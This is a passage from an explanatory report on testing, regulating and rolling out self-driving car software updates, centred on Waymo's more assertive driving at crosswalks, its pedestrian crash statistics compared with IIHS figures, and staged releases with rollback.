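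The claim about simulated pedestrians is the hardest to support before release, because few real pedestrians have encountered the new behaviour. The company can film early encounters, but a safety driver will usually be in the car, which may change how people react. The company should therefore treat the claim as provisional and check it again when the first cars drive without anyone in the driver's seat.

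Before it runs the tests, the company should also write down which results would stop a release. Once it has announced a launch date, its staff will find it easier to explain away a bad result.

### Who can refuse a release

Waymo says it checks each new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations. These checks include the comparison with an attentive human driver described earlier. The company uses its safety case to examine whether the approval process is adequate. Separating the two is sensible, because an unsafe version can pass every test if the tests omit something important. But Waymo's public summary gives no thresholds, so outsiders can't tell from it how many close passes would stop a release. It also doesn't identify who could insist on stopping one.

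The people who make this decision should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date, but they do have to consider the harm of refusing. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for starting a service in a new city, where the alternative is human driving, but not for updating the software in a city where the company already operates, because the alternative there is the previous version. An update that doubled pedestrian injuries might still be far safer than human drivers, but it would injure people the previous version would not have.

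### What regulators require

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve driving software before release, but it can investigate afterwards and order a recall. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). Companies would have reported data and undergone independent assessment in exchange for possible exemptions from vehicle standards.

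NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. It expected few companies to join, according to Mondaq (2026). An industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council wanted to make the programme mandatory. The council had the better argument on safety grounds, since a company with weak evidence has the least reason to volunteer for an independent check.

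NHTSA now plans to test how self-driving cars behave. It will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" the cars need (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*), and it wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership that began in July 2026 to gather data for a national standard. If the partnership runs the full three years, it will end about six months after NHTSA's target date, so the agency may have to write its tests with incomplete data.

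Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Stillman that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the standard. That certainty would make the tests fair and easy to enforce, but it would also let developers tune a car to the tests. If the mannequin always steps out 2 seconds before the car arrives, a planner could pass and still do badly at 3 seconds. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing a range of conditions and picking the exact ones on the day of the test.

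The announced plans do not mention assertiveness, but two tests could cover it. In the first, a mannequin moves onto the crosswalk as the car edges forward, and the car has to stop. In the second, the mannequin stays well back from the kerb, and the car has to proceed within a set time. Together, the tests would detect both reckless and overly hesitant driving. NHTSA has a reason to want both, because in July it also told developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews.

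California requires permission in advance. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry passengers. The state can also act quickly when something goes wrong, as it did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the October 2023 crash. But Waymo already held its San Francisco permits when it made its cars more assertive in 2025, so a permit doesn't guarantee that officials have examined how a car currently drives.

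Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a car to be capable of driving itself safely and legally before the government authorises it. The draft safety principles discussed earlier define "safely" by comparison with careful and competent human drivers.

Existing international rules also compare the car with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles. Both require the absence of unreasonable risk, but only the EU rule ties its criteria to the conditions in which the car operates. This matters at a crosswalk because a benchmark from motorway driving does not show how careful drivers treat pedestrians. The review also finds it unclear how authorities could use these rules to address anything beyond crash statistics. The newer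 draft UN regulation adds a review of the manufacturer's safety case and reporting after release.

China has introduced self-driving vehicles through pilot programmes, in which national ministries approve the vehicles and cities decide where they may operate. Like California's permits, these programmes give officials more direct control over where a car drives than over how readily it pulls into a gap in traffic.

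Most of these rules are based on a car's crashes or on a comparison with a human driver. A car that frightened pedestrians without touching them could have a low crash count, and officials might learn about the problem only from complaints.

### Waymo's road record

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo later compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans*. They also found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

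By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles and had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance, a reduction of 93 percent. Seven is a small number, but if the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably between 84 and 97 percent.

The human benchmark comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's actual count of seven is still 89 percent lower.

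### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and incidents in which a human was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

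By that standard, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

The IIHS result is much less certain for pedestrians than for crashes overall:

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Waymo crashes involving pedestrians | 7 | 1 |
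| Human crashes involving pedestrians, per million miles | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 93% lower | 76% lower |

The IIHS figure is based on only one crash, so it is compatible with anything from a 97 percent reduction to a 69 percent increase. The study is evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often overall, but it doesn't establish that they hit fewer pedestrians.

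Waymo's human benchmark for pedestrians is also about four times as high as the one in the IIHS study. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in location. The IIHS comparison for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, which tend to have more pedestrians. The gap is wider for injury crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, at 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's.

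Waymo's method is better suited to judging cars that drive mostly in dense districts, but it relies on the company's own model of how risk varies between streets. Even so, the benchmark would have to be 13 times too high for Waymo's cars to hit pedestrians as often as human drivers do. Waymo's seven crashes amount to 0.026 per million miles, 69 percent below even the lower IIHS benchmark, though the comparison is rough because the cities, years and definitions of a crash differ.

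Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements about which crashes people would report were subjective. They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which lowers the injury rate. The empty cars are a fair objection to comparisons of all injury crashes, but not to the pedestrian figures, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

Beating the average human driver is also a low bar, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it an "unlivable standard". The results apply only to Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them.

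### Old miles and new software

The 56.7-million-mile study ended before San Francisco residents noticed Waymo's more assertive driving. The Autopian describes a Waymo car that, at about that time, waited at a green light because people kept crossing in front of it. A low crash rate among cars that wait like this is weak evidence about the safety of cars that edge forward.

Subtracting an earlier edition of Waymo's data from the latest one gives a more recent figure. The earlier edition covered about 170.7 million miles and listed five pedestrian injury crashes, compared with an expected 66 for human drivers, according to Waymo. If Waymo has not reclassified any crashes since, its cars had two more in the next 100 million miles, roughly the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have had about 27 over the same distance. The collision with the girl in Santa Monica is probably one of the two.

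The drop from 27 crashes to two doesn't establish whether newer software is as safe as older software, because Waymo would have expected only about three crashes at the earlier rate. If its cars had become twice as dangerous to pedestrians, it would have expected about six, with a 7 percent chance of two or fewer. The comparison is also less clear because the cars became more assertive during 2025, within the earlier period.

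Waiting for more crashes takes too long. The fleet would have to drive about 360 million miles to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting that an update had doubled the pedestrian injury rate, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 90 weeks, and Waymo would have changed the software many times by then. Waymo combines data from its releases because dividing the miles between versions leaves too few crashes to analyse.

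Crash counts also miss much of what pedestrians experience. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data usually leave out vehicles that nothing touched. It therefore omits a pedestrian who jumps back from a Waymo, falls and breaks a wrist, as well as people who step back unharmed or give up on crossing. An assertive car could keep a low crash rate by making pedestrians get out of its way more often.

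### Releasing an update in stages

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by giving it to a few cars first. It might proceed as follows:

1. Run the new planner in the background while the old one drives, and compare their decisions.
2. Let the new planner drive with a safety driver on the streets where it will work.
3. Install it in 1 percent of the driverless fleet, chosen at random, so that both versions drive on similar streets at similar times.
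4. Expand to 10 percent and then to the whole fleet if the results stay within limits set in advance.

In a fleet with 8 million pedestrian encounters a week, 1 percent of the cars have 80,000. If the new version injured people at ten times the rate in the illustrative budget, running it on those cars would injure 0.4 people a week on average, while running it on the whole fleet would injure 40. The small trial protects people, but it will probably cause too few injuries for a count to reveal the problem.

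Close passes are common enough for a week's trial to show whether their rate has changed. Suppose the old version passes within one second of a pedestrian in 8 of every 10,000 encounters. The trial cars should then have about 64 close passes in a week. If the new version doubles the rate, they will have about 128, which is far too many to be due to chance. The company should also use recordings from the cars' sensors to count how often people stop suddenly, step back or change direction. It should report close passes by speed, because passing someone at 1 m/s is much less dangerous than passing them at 6 m/s.

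If the results exceed a limit, the company has to return the cars to the previous software, which engineers call a rollback. Waymo took 12 days to install its first school bus fix across its fleet. If a rollback took that long, a fleet with 8 million encounters a week would have almost 14 million before every car had changed back, and a fault that doubled the illustrative injury rate would hurt about seven more people.

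A rollback can also bring back faults that the update had fixed. It is safer to give the new manoeuvre its own switch, so that the company can stop the cars from edging forward while keeping the other improvements. This is harder with an end-to-end network, in which no separate piece of code controls the manoeuvre.

Outsiders need better data to check any of this. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the current federal system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location. If companies also had to publish the software version for those miles and for each crash, researchers could compare an update's crash rate with that of the version before it. NHTSA is preparing a rule on incident reporting, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp*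 (2026), and could include this requirement.

Even a well-run trial can't show how pedestrians will adapt. While only 1 percent of the cars edge forward, people will still expect robotaxis to wait. Once the whole fleet does it, some people may learn to hold back, others may step out sooner to claim their turn, and some may avoid the crossing. For months after the full release, the company therefore has to keep counting close passes, pedestrians who step back, and people who use the crosswalk.
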